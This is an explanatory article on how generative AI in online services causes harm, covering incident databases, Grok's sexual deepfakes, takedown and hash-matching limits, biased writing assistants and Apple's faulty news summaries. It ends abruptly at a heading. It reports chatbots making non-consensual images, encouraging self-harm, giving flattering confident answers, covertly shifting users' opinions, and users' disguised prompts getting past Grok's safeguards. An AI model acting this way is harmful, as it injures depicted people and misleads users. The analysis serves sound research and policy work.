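# How Generative AI in Online Services Can Cause Harm

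## What a generative system in an online service does

A generative system is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to an input. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have put such systems into search engines, social networks, messaging apps and photo editors. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the chatbot as the default form of AI, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together reached billions of monthly users by late 2025. Generated content is what a service's own system makes, usually because a user asked for it. User-posted content is material that a person made or chose and uploaded for others to see. Generated content can harm the person who asked for it, as when a system gives a wrong answer about medicine, or someone who may never have used the system, as when it produces a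 faked nude photograph of them.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks the assistant in a messaging app, "Can I have wine with my sleeping tablets?" The app combines this question with other text to form the context, which is everything the model receives when it produces an output. The company's instructions usually come first and set the assistant's name, tone and forbidden subjects. Earlier messages from the conversation follow. Many services add stored memory (such as a note from last month that this user sleeps badly) and profile details such as age, language and country. If the service has connected the model to a search engine, the context also includes text from a few retrieved web pages.

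The model receives the company's instructions, the user's words, retrieved pages and saved memories as one long sequence. Training teaches it to give the company's instructions more weight than text in a retrieved page, but nothing guarantees that it will. A mistaken web page or an out-of-date memory can therefore change the answer, just as the user's words can.

The model then writes a reply. Classifiers, which are models that sort requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and forbidden, may check both the question and the answer. They sometimes block content that should be allowed and allow content that should be blocked. If the answer passes, the app shows it to the user or, in some services, posts it where others can read it. The service records how the user responds, such as by giving a thumbs-up, asking a follow-up question, or closing the window. Some of those records may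 later help train a new version of the model.

In the usual design, the model does not change during a conversation, and only the context grows. When a chatbot's manner shifts over a long exchange with one person, the shift comes from the accumulated context. A change in training, by contrast, alters the answers every user gets.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the sequence so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.03 (illustrative figures). The model computes these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, which are set during training so that it predicts a very large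 body of text well. The same procedure produces true and false sentences with equal fluency. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Many image generators instead start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the user's description.

Predicting text well does not make a model a useful assistant, so developers train it further on human judgements. In the classic method, people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that fits those choices:

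P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance that a rater prefers A, and a two-point lead for A means about an 88% chance. The developer then uses the score as a reward signal, adjusting the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Developers now also use automatic checks, such as running code that the model has written, and ratings from other models.

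Ratings can mislead because a rater can judge only the text of an answer. Someone who does not know whether wine and sleeping tablets mix may well prefer the warmer and more confident answer, which then gets the higher score. Rewarding a model for clicks or return visits creates different problems. Similar training also makes different products alike. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from several developers, asked for a metaphor for time, gave one of only two answers. Competing services could come to share an error in the same way.

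### Where the output goes

A standalone chatbot, such as the ChatGPT app, shows its answer to one person, who went there to get it. Some are companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant. People also confide in general-purpose assistants.

People encounter chatbots inside search engines and social networks when they came for something else. In search, the chatbot replaces a list of sources the user could compare with a single written answer. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this hides the choice of what to leave out, and that links beneath the answer can increase users' trust in it without removing its errors. On a social network, the exchange with the chatbot may be public. Users of X have used its chatbot, Grok, in replies to other people's posts to produce undressed versions of the people pictured.

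A creation tool gives the user a file, such as a picture, voice recording or video. The tool's maker may never learn where the file goes. The user can post it on another company's service, where a recommender system (the part that selects and orders what each person sees) may show it to many people.

### Pathways from output to injury

A pathway is the chain of steps that starts with a request or a design choice, leads to an output that someone is exposed to, and ends in an injury. The answers to five questions describe a pathway, and they vary a good deal even among well-known types of cases.

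| | Invented court cases | Undressed photo under a post | Private talk about suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | A lawyer asks for precedents | A stranger summons the chatbot | A distressed user confides in a chatbot |
| What does the system produce? | Citations to cases that do not exist | A fake sexual image | A reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| Who sees it? | The lawyer, then the court | Anyone who reads the thread | The user |
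| Who suffers the injury? | The lawyer and the client | The person in the photo | The user, and those close to them |
| Who could notice? | The lawyer, the other side, the judge | The person pictured, readers, the service | Hardly anyone outside the service |

The first column is a real case in which Zachariah Crabill, a lawyer in Colorado Springs, filed a motion that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The court denied the motion. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a talk by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, attributes the incident to the model's hallucination and the lawyer's failure to check, neither of which would have done damage in court alone.

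Generative AI can harm the user, a person whom the output depicts or describes, or the public, as when a fabricated picture misleads voters. These groups need different safeguards. An on-screen warning may protect a user, but it does nothing for a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered. Crabill's client does not fit neatly into any of the three groups, because the output did not mention the client, who was harmed when someone else relied on it.

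Deliberate misuse is also distinct from harm in ordinary use. *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides six mechanisms of harm into intentional ones, which include misuse and harm by design, and unintentional ones, which include AI failures. A service can refuse or ban a malicious user, but when harm comes from ordinary use there may be nobody to ban, because the user asked a reasonable question and believed the answer.

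### What the records contain

Much of the evidence on how often each kind of pathway occurs comes from public incident databases, which editors compile mostly from news reports. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. Two researchers coded each incident by hand for the type of output, the people harmed, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. They practised on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

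Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, or 40%. The next most common factors were problems with how developers collected and used data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80) and hallucination (56). Text was the most common output (219 incidents), followed by images (93), video (76) and audio (49); the remaining 62 involved more than one type. Malicious use was the most common factor for every type except text. The harms listed in the talk include 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft, 95 of political manipulation and 46 of sexualisation, as well as five deaths.

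Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. When users were harmed, hallucination was the most frequent cause. By contrast, an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that the harm was mostly unintended and mostly fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that generative AI causes harm differently from older AI. They may be right, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, which could explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues also recorded the worst case wherever the outcome was unknown. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong.

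*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google, draws on people's own accounts. A language model searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and picked out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm or distress from AI. It then built a taxonomy from those posts, without starting from an expert list. The taxonomy has 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and one post can fall under several.

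User frustration is the largest category, with 45% of posts, and much of it is routine complaints about the product. Hallucinations and other inaccuracies account for 16%, psychological distress for 14% and privacy for about 13%. Deepfakes and other synthetic media abuse make up under 3%, despite their prominence in the news. More than 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing. The 499 incidents include only one case of addiction to AI and one of over-reliance on it, while Rowe and colleagues' model classified 19,100 posts as dependence on AI.

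The 19,100 posts are unconfirmed reports, and in a hand-checked sample, about three in ten of the posts the filter had selected did not describe harm from AI. Half of the psychological category is anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and the future, which no particular output caused. The study also covers many systems that are not generative, such as delivery apps that set drivers' pay and faulty robot vacuum cleaners. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more often American than the general population. The posts are better evidence of which problems people describe than of how many people have them.

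### Why counts do not measure how common a harm is

The number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, set out to separate. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the record

If the count doubles, any of the three may have doubled. The last is small and uneven because someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the people who run a database have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. This process easily captures a shocking chatbot reply to an articulate American but misses most slow harm to people in countries with little press coverage. Only 123 named people supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database.

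Mengesha and colleagues tried this separation on conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The team also made its own estimate. It took OpenAI's figures for how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and how often its models respond badly, and applied them to all chatbots. By this estimate, such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to about a third, although the rise in database entries looks like a sharp deterioration.

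These rough numbers depend on every company's chatbot behaving like ChatGPT, and a bad response does not necessarily injure anyone. The team's model put only 59% weight on the interpretation that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew. Even so, the estimate is in the millions and the news-based record has a dozen entries, which shows how little of the problem such a record can capture.

Self-driving cars allow a firmer test of how well news coverage tracks incidents, because California requires companies to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The two were barely correlated (0.12), and allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20. Nobody can run the same check on chatbots and image generators,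 because they have no comparable register, but there is little reason to expect news coverage to track their incidents more closely.

Some of the distortions have a known direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI increases reports, while familiarity may later reduce them, so even a trend within one database can mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Slow harms such as dependence rarely produce an event that a journalist can date, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that they are probably under-counted. None of those incidents came with the child's own account. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and the companies' own data instead for harms that are very common, such as sexual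 deepfakes, or very private, such as conversations about suicide.

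## How generated content differs from content that users post

Generated content differs from user-posted content in several practical ways. One is that many chatbot conversations are private, which keeps them out of incident databases. For example, a member of a health forum might post the bad advice that a glass of wine with sleeping tablets is harmless, where other members can read it, while an assistant might give someone the same advice in a private chat.

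| | Forum post | Assistant's private reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it? | A forum member | The service's model, working from the user's question and the rest of the context |
| Does it exist before someone asks? | Yes, perhaps for years | No |
| Who reads it? | Everyone who opens the thread | The user |
| Does it adapt to the reader? | No, everyone gets the same words | It can, for example by mentioning that this user sleeps badly |
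| What does another one cost? | Somebody's time | Almost nothing |
| Can other users see and report it? | Yes, and they can post a correction underneath | No |
| What record remains? | A dated post under a username, until someone removes it | The user's chat history and the company's logs |

Companies' contracts complicate the question of who makes the content. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the standalone version of Grok, classify both the user's input and Grok's output as "User Content" and make the user responsible for both. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) also makes users of the social network responsible for their prompts and outputs. Such clauses divide responsibility between a company and its customer, but the company's model still composes the pictures, and a woman shown in one may have no contract with either company.

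A generator can tailor its wording to one reader, whereas a recommender system does not change the wording of posts. This makes a harmful reply harder to reproduce. When someone logs in to Grok through X, SpaceXSI's terms allow it to use the person's profile, location, post history and earlier conversations with Grok. A researcher who later asks the same question from a new account may get a different answer.

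The ease of generating another item matters most when no other user sees the results. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports an allegation, in a proposed class action, that a man used Grok to make 7,000 sexual images of his stepdaughter from a single photograph without the system flagging anything. If the allegation is true, no other user was in a position to report any of those images.

Outsiders can also study public output in a way they cannot study private chats. The French nonprofit AI Forensics estimated what share of the images from Grok's account on X showed people in minimal clothing. The company decides who reviews private chats. SpaceXSI's staff may review them for purposes such as investigating misuse, and the company may take up to 30 days to delete a chat after a user asks, unless the law requires otherwise. If someone learns months later that a stranger made a fake of her,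 the only remaining copy may be on his phone.

### Why takedown suits a post and not a private reply

Notice and takedown is the standard remedy for harmful posts: someone tells the service about an item, and the service checks it and removes it. Its benefit is the exposure that would otherwise have followed:

views prevented = views the item would have had in total − views before removal

Suppose a post would get 100 views an hour for 30 days, or 72,000 in total. A reader reports it almost immediately, and the service removes it 48 hours later, the time limit that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, gives for non-consensual intimate images. By then the post has had 4,800 views, and removal prevents the other 67,200. Real posts often get most of their views early, so a slow removal prevents fewer views than in this example, but it usually still prevents some.

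A private reply has one reader, who sees it within seconds, so removing it later prevents only the user's own rereading. The process usually fails earlier, at the reporting stage. Only the person who believed the advice about wine could report it, and they may have taken the tablets by the time they learn it was wrong. Deleting the reply also doesn't protect the next user who asks, because the model will write a new one.

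The duties that regulators place on hosts have the same limit. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* describes systems that minimise how long the most serious illegal content is present. That is a sensible target for a post, but a generated reply can do all its damage in its first minute. Reporting a private reply can still be useful because the company may change the model or its filters, but this helps only later users.

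The American Take It Down Act of 2025 has a related gap for images. DiResta and Szóka (2026) explain in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that a platform that receives a valid report must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act does not require Grok to stop a user from uploading the same photograph and making a new version.

### Why hash matching cannot recognise a new file

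Services catch many illegal images without waiting for a report. In hash matching, software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, for each uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already identified as illegal. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives a simplified example. The software turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. For each square it writes a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the average, and joins the digits into a hash such as 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

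The software then looks for a stored hash that is close enough:

distance(hash of the new file, a hash in the database) ≤ ε

If the distance is the share of digits that differ and the service sets the tolerance, ε, at 0.1, two files match when at most two of their 25 digits differ. A looser tolerance catches more altered copies but also wrongly flags more innocent pictures.

Perceptual hashing, the kind in Ofcom's example, can recognise pictures that someone has cropped, resized or slightly altered, as Internet Watch Foundation's *Separating fact from fiction on the technology* points out. The foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed. A popular explanation of why hashing fails on AI images is therefore mistaken. Gioino (2026), in *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*, writes that changing one pixel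 slightly gives a picture a completely new fingerprint, but that is true of cryptographic hashing, which finds exact copies, and not of perceptual hashing.

The main obstacle to hash matching is that a database cannot hold the hash of a picture that has only just been generated. Hashing compares whole pictures, without identifying who or what is in them. Ofcom notes that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two similar photographs of different hamburgers may. So a fake of a woman in a new pose will probably match nothing, even if the database already holds fifty other fakes of her. A match is more likely when someone has used a generator to make a small change to a known image, because most of the picture is still the same. The source photograph is often not in the database either. Gioino gives the example of a child's picture on a school football team's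 web page, which no database of illegal images would contain.

Hash matching works as well on a fake as on any photograph once someone has found the fake and added its hash to a database. A UK ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2026) describes a measure to stop people re-uploading "known" intimate images. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends hash matching for intimate images and warns that generative AI is increasing this kind of abuse. Matching also remains valuable because most illegal material is not generated. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, a small share of everything they dealt with. But somebody has to find, check and hash each new fake before matching can detect it, and the person making the fakes can generate another with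 one more prompt.

### Refusing before anything exists

A company that runs a generator can refuse a request before the content is made. A photo-sharing site can refuse to display a picture, but it cannot stop someone from taking it, and takedown and hash matching work only on files that already exist. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports that, according to xAI, Grok refused some prompts from a man the company later sued.

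The operator of a generator also has better information than a host. Someone looking at a nude photograph of an adult usually cannot tell whether the person agreed to its publication, which is why, as DiResta and Szóka note, hosts depend on reports. A generator receives an ordinary photograph and an instruction to undress the person in it. The result will be fake, and the request is a strong reason to suspect that the person has not consented.

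Unlike an individual user, an operator can also change what every user can make. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, Google switched off Gemini's image generation until it had fixed the fault. X at first responded to the sexualised images from Grok by limiting image generation to paying users.

A company has this control only over its own service. The Internet Watch Foundation describes how people use a few dozen pictures and an ordinary home computer to adapt freely available models to one child's likeness, then run them offline. No company sees those requests, so hosts still have to deal with the results when somebody uploads them.

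### Does a built-in generator erase the line between platform and user?

*Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*, an essay on the law and policy site Just Security, argues that when a company builds a generator into its platform, the platform's own capability produces the content. Rules for online platforms assume instead that the platform supplies capabilities, such as hosting, search and recommendations, and that users supply content. Under that assumption, regulators can restrict what the system is able to do, or have particular posts removed, labelled or shown to fewer people.

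The essay therefore treats Grok's ability to make the images as their proximate cause. It argues that punishing each user separately overlooks the feature that makes the harm easy to cause, repeatable and foreseeable. It compares this to product liability, under which a manufacturer can be held responsible for a dangerous design even though a customer was using the product. The essay also argues that removing images takes more work as their number grows, and the generator keeps running in the meantime. Blocking requests country by country fails too, it says, because a user abroad can make a fake of a British woman that reaches Britain within minutes. It concludes that X should restrict prompts for such images for users everywhere.

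Grok's owners reply that users write the prompts and decide what to share. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that in early January 2026 X's safety team responded to criticism by warning users about their prompts, without apologising for what Grok could do. xAI, as Grok's developer was then known, made the same argument in court that July. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that it sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, alleging that he used Grok to create child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms. According to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, the company calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and accuses him of designing misleading prompts to get past its safeguards. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit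 against a user tests who is responsible* notes that xAI was also defending itself at the time against claims that the developer should be held responsible for what Grok makes.

The reply has some merit. The user chooses the victim, often supplies the photograph and, in a private chat, decides whether anyone else will see the result. People could already make such pictures in Photoshop, and few would blame the company that sells it. Someone who works hard to disguise a forbidden request bears much of the blame, and a court can hold that person responsible without excusing the company from repairing its safeguards.

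"Neutral" is nonetheless a poor description of a system that refuses some requests. xAI had already decided which pictures Grok would and would not make, and only xAI could change that decision. Users also do not always make a separate decision to share the result. When someone asked for an altered picture in a reply on X, Grok posted it in the thread. The argument is weakest where nobody intended harm. SpaceXSI's terms make users responsible for checking that answers are accurate, but a person who asks whether wine is safe with sleeping tablets asks because they do not know.

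Much of the disagreement is about how much effort the user needed to get the material. The essay's argument concerns systems that produce unlawful material in response to "trivial" prompts. That includes a generator that makes a nude image of a stranger on a plain request, but not one that does so only after an elaborate deception. If xAI's allegations are true, at least some of the man's requests involved such deception. Testers can often find out which kind of system they have by sending plain requests and counting the refusals. But strict laws against possessing child sexual abuse material also deter people from testing whether a model will produce it. DiResta and Szóka want Congress to consider protecting testers who act in good faith.

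### Cases that are partly generated and partly posted

A generated image becomes user-posted content when someone uploads it. If another company's tool made the image, the host receives only the file and has the same options as with any other picture. If the host's own tool made it, the host has a chance to stop it both when the user requests it and when the user posts it.

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies divide responsibility for generated content with their users, based on public policy pages collected from 40 popular social platforms in spring 2025. Seventeen platforms offered their own generative tools, and 14 of those described controls on what the tools produce or how users may share it. Nine label the output automatically, and two, LinkedIn and TikTok, describe another safety check when the user posts it. Yet the rules for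 users often make them responsible for the output. Pinterest's terms for its business tools make the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether an output is accurate and fit to publish. Gao and colleagues interpret the safeguards as a sign that platforms regard themselves as co-producers, which is hard to reconcile with such terms. The study covers stated policies, and the companies' practice may differ.

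Grok's public replies on X are a harder case because Grok generates an image and posts it in the same step. Other users can see and report the image, and X can take it down before more people view it. But the person in the picture may already have received it as a notification, and if users keep making requests, she receives one image after another.

On some companion services, users can create chatbot characters for other people to talk to. The creator typically writes a name, a description and perhaps an opening line, and the model writes the rest of the character's side of every conversation. The description resembles a post because it stays up, visitors can read it, and removing it prevents future conversations with that character. The Internet Watch Foundation has found chatbots on the open web that invite users into simulated child sexual abuse, and their premise alone justifies removing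 them. But a character with an innocent description can still produce harmful replies, which a moderator who reads only the description will miss.

Platforms play a larger part in producing summaries. Gao and colleagues found 10 platforms that used generative AI for purposes such as summarising users' posts, answering questions or reading posts aloud. YouTube, for example, offers AI summaries of videos, and Quora shows AI answers to some of its users' questions. The facts may come from users' posts, but the model selects which to include and generates the wording. If it drops the word "not" from a user's warning about a medicine, removing the original post would punish a user who was right. Readers who see a summary when they open a page have not written a prompt, so the platform can hardly argue that they control the tool.

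### What does not change

The origin of a harmful post often makes little difference to the harm it does. In *Moderating Synthetic Content*, Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) imagine two people posting that geologists recommend eating a small rock every day. One person made the claim up, and the other copied it from a chatbot. Readers who do not know where the claim came from are equally likely to believe it and come to harm in either case. The same reasoning applies to a faked recording of a politician or a sexual image made without consent, so Fisher and colleagues argue that platforms should enforce the same rules however the content was made. Their argument is persuasive for posts, but it does not show that a service can rely on those rules to govern a chatbot's private replies, which other users never see.

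Generated material also has to reach people, and it often does so through ordinary posts. Fisher and colleagues cite a count of 47 million views for sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift that circulated on X in January 2024. A 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues that AI has made disinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute. Its example is a crude AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market. The essay attributes the picture's success to the posting account's blue check mark, which made the account look like a news organisation, and to reposts by accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. It suggests that an old photograph of a bombing could have worked as well.

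Generated content doesn't have to spread widely to harm one person. Someone can use a sexual deepfake for blackmail without publishing it, and a scammer with a cloned voice only has to convince whoever answers the phone. The essay cites an employee who sent €220,000 to a foreign bank account because he thought his boss had told him to.

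## Harm through generated messages

Generative AI can suggest the end of a user's sentence in an email program, condense a pile of unread alerts on a phone into one, or write a thousand different letters for a fraudster to send to strangers. The email user sees the suggested words before anyone else does and can change them, but experiments suggest that this is a weak safeguard.

### When the service helps someone write

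Online services offer writing help as suggested replies (a few ready-made answers beneath an incoming message), autocomplete (which continues a sentence the user has begun), and whole drafts or rewrites. Researchers have mostly worried about how the suggestions affect the writer's own opinions.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in favour of social media in one group and against it in the other. People with the favourable assistant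 were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided.

Laziness explains some of the difference in the posts. People who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most closely, but those who took four to six minutes also followed it, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Few people noticed the assistant's slant, and even among those whose views it contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

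GPT-3 is long out of date, and some of the same researchers have since repeated the work with later models in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose autocomplete favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The team had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. The opinions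 of those who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not change. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

The shift in the first experiment also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions. Reading suggestions may be enough to cause it. But these users chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group from the start.

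In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that swinging an election takes only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. The experiments are far from showing that autocomplete could do this. The researchers chose which side the assistant argued, measured opinions soon after the writing, and did not test whether the change lasted or affected a vote. Commercial assistants also have biases, but they are not usually told to argue one side of every question.

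*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how suggestions have this effect. The researchers replayed writing sessions to 19 people, asking what they had been thinking at each point, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Someone writing alone searches their memory for a point and then puts it into words. When a suggestion appears at every pause, the writer instead reads it and decides whether to agree. A person trying to remember how a cousin found work through Facebook may be offered a sentence about cyberbullying, agree that cyberbullying is bad, and write the next paragraph about that. Topics the assistant suggested tended to turn up in the finished essays, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted word for word. The writers felt in control because they could always edit. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might also adjust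 their opinions to fit what they have just written, or have the suggested arguments fresh in mind. Her experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

Whole drafts written by AI can also give readers a false impression of the user. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version based on the same person's rating, bullet points or paragraph, which the person could edit to reflect their opinion. Participants changed the draft only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

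Other people then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. The writers also seemed better educated and richer. The distortion was about half as large when the model rewrote a full paragraph as when it worked only from a rating.

Most writers said they did not want to look more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect made no reliable difference to how often they edited the draft or preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not help either. Röttger and colleagues cut the effect by more than half by generating several drafts and choosing the one that a trained scoring model predicted would distort least. Writers preferred those drafts to their own text 49% of the time, down from 59%, partly, it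 seems, because the drafts also sounded less confident and less clear. A company that chooses drafts by what users like therefore has little reason to use this method.

The damage is probably slight for most messages, and people may edit more carefully when a job or a friendship depends on the wording. But if AI turns a tenant's mild complaint into a confident demand, the landlord may answer differently, and neither of them will know that the AI's wording was the reason.

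### When the service summarises what others wrote

The best-documented failure of a generated summary involved Apple's news alerts. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, launched in the UK in December 2024. One feature condensed the alerts a user had missed into a single notification. Within days, some users received a notification falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The notification appeared to be a BBC story, and the BBC complained to Apple. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, asked Apple to withdraw the feature.

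The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more errors, both on 3 January 2025. One notification said that Littler had won the championship, when he had only won his semi-final the night before. Its other two items, on South Korea and flu, were correct. Hours later, some users of the BBC Sport app read that the "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the original story appears to have been about another player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

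Apple responded that month by promising an update to "further clarify" which notifications were summaries, according to the Irish Examiner's *Apple says it will update AI feature after inaccurate news alerts*. Critics said this did not go far enough. After another error in a summary of Washington Post stories, Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps and put summaries for other apps in italics, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

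The feature came back later in 2025 with iOS 26, the next major version of the iPhone's software. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes the test version. Users chose whether to turn on news summaries and saw a warning in red that a summary might change a headline's meaning and that they should verify it. The warning is honest, but someone who checks every summary against the headline saves no time.

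The errors were hard for the BBC to find because publishers do not see the summaries. Each phone summarises whichever alerts its owner has missed, so most summaries are probably unique. The BBC also had no faulty post to take down. Many readers would have mistaken the notification for the BBC's own words. They could report a bad summary to Apple, but as of early January Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received.

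The known harm was brief damage to the reputations of the people named and of the publisher. Anyone who believed the alert about Littler would have learned the truth by that evening. Some distortions are much harder to notice. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model that runs on Apple's devices with 200 generated news stories. Its summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was white, 64% when the person was Black and over 80% when the person was Hispanic or Asian. In 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented a connection 15% of the time, usually one that matched a stereotype, while a Google model a third of its size did so 6% of the time. Those scenarios were built to expose bias, so the rates for everyday alerts are probably different. But a reader who sees one summary at a time can't notice that the model mentions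 some people's ethnicity more often than others'.

### What gets cheaper for scammers and harassers

People outside the company can use a generator to send messages in bulk. Whether this pays a fraudster depends on much more than the writing:

profit = messages sent × share delivered × share of recipients who pay × average payment − costs

Suppose a fraudster sends 100,000 emails, spam filters let 5% through, and one in a thousand of the people who receive them pays £400. He gets £2,000 from five victims (all figures are illustrative). If every email is the same, AI saves him almost no work, because he only has to write one text and copy it. But if he spends five minutes tailoring each email to its recipient, the writing takes more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work. A language model can write the tailored emails quickly and cheaply, including in languages he does not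 speak.

A romance scammer may exchange messages with a victim for weeks before asking for money, which used to limit how many victims one person could manage. A generative model can keep hundreds of these conversations going. It can also word every message differently, which defeats filters that look for repeated text, much as new images evade hash matching.

The fraudster's other costs stay roughly the same. He still needs working accounts or phone numbers, a way past filters that look at the sender's behaviour, and a bank account that can receive the money without leading the police to him. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay made the same point about distributing disinformation. The argument is good for identical spam but less convincing for tailored fraud, where cheaper writing can raise the share of recipients who pay, so the same number of delivered messages brings in more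 money.

Röttger and colleagues tested whether AI-written text leads readers to trust a stranger with more money. They gave 802 readers 20p in each of four rounds. Readers could send some of it to the writer of a paragraph they had just read, who would receive triple that amount and could return as much as they liked. On average, readers sent 1.56p more to writers whose paragraphs had been written by AI. The difference was 2.49p where the AI version had greatly changed the impression the writer made, and 0.58p where it had changed little. The sums were tiny and the writers were not fraudsters, so the experiment does not measure fraud, but fraudsters rely on the same trust in a stranger's writing.

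Losses to AI-written fraud are hard to count directly because victims who report a theft seldom know whether the thief used AI to write the email. The impersonation cases that Li and colleagues counted are not limited to text, and they provide little evidence of how much AI has added to fraud.

A harasser needs to reach only one person. Sending that person hundreds of insults in different voices used to take a group or a lot of time, but one person with several accounts can now do it in an evening using a text generator. Blocking particular words won't help the target much. Limits on messages from strangers, or on how fast new accounts can send messages, should work equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

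### False accounts in a real forum

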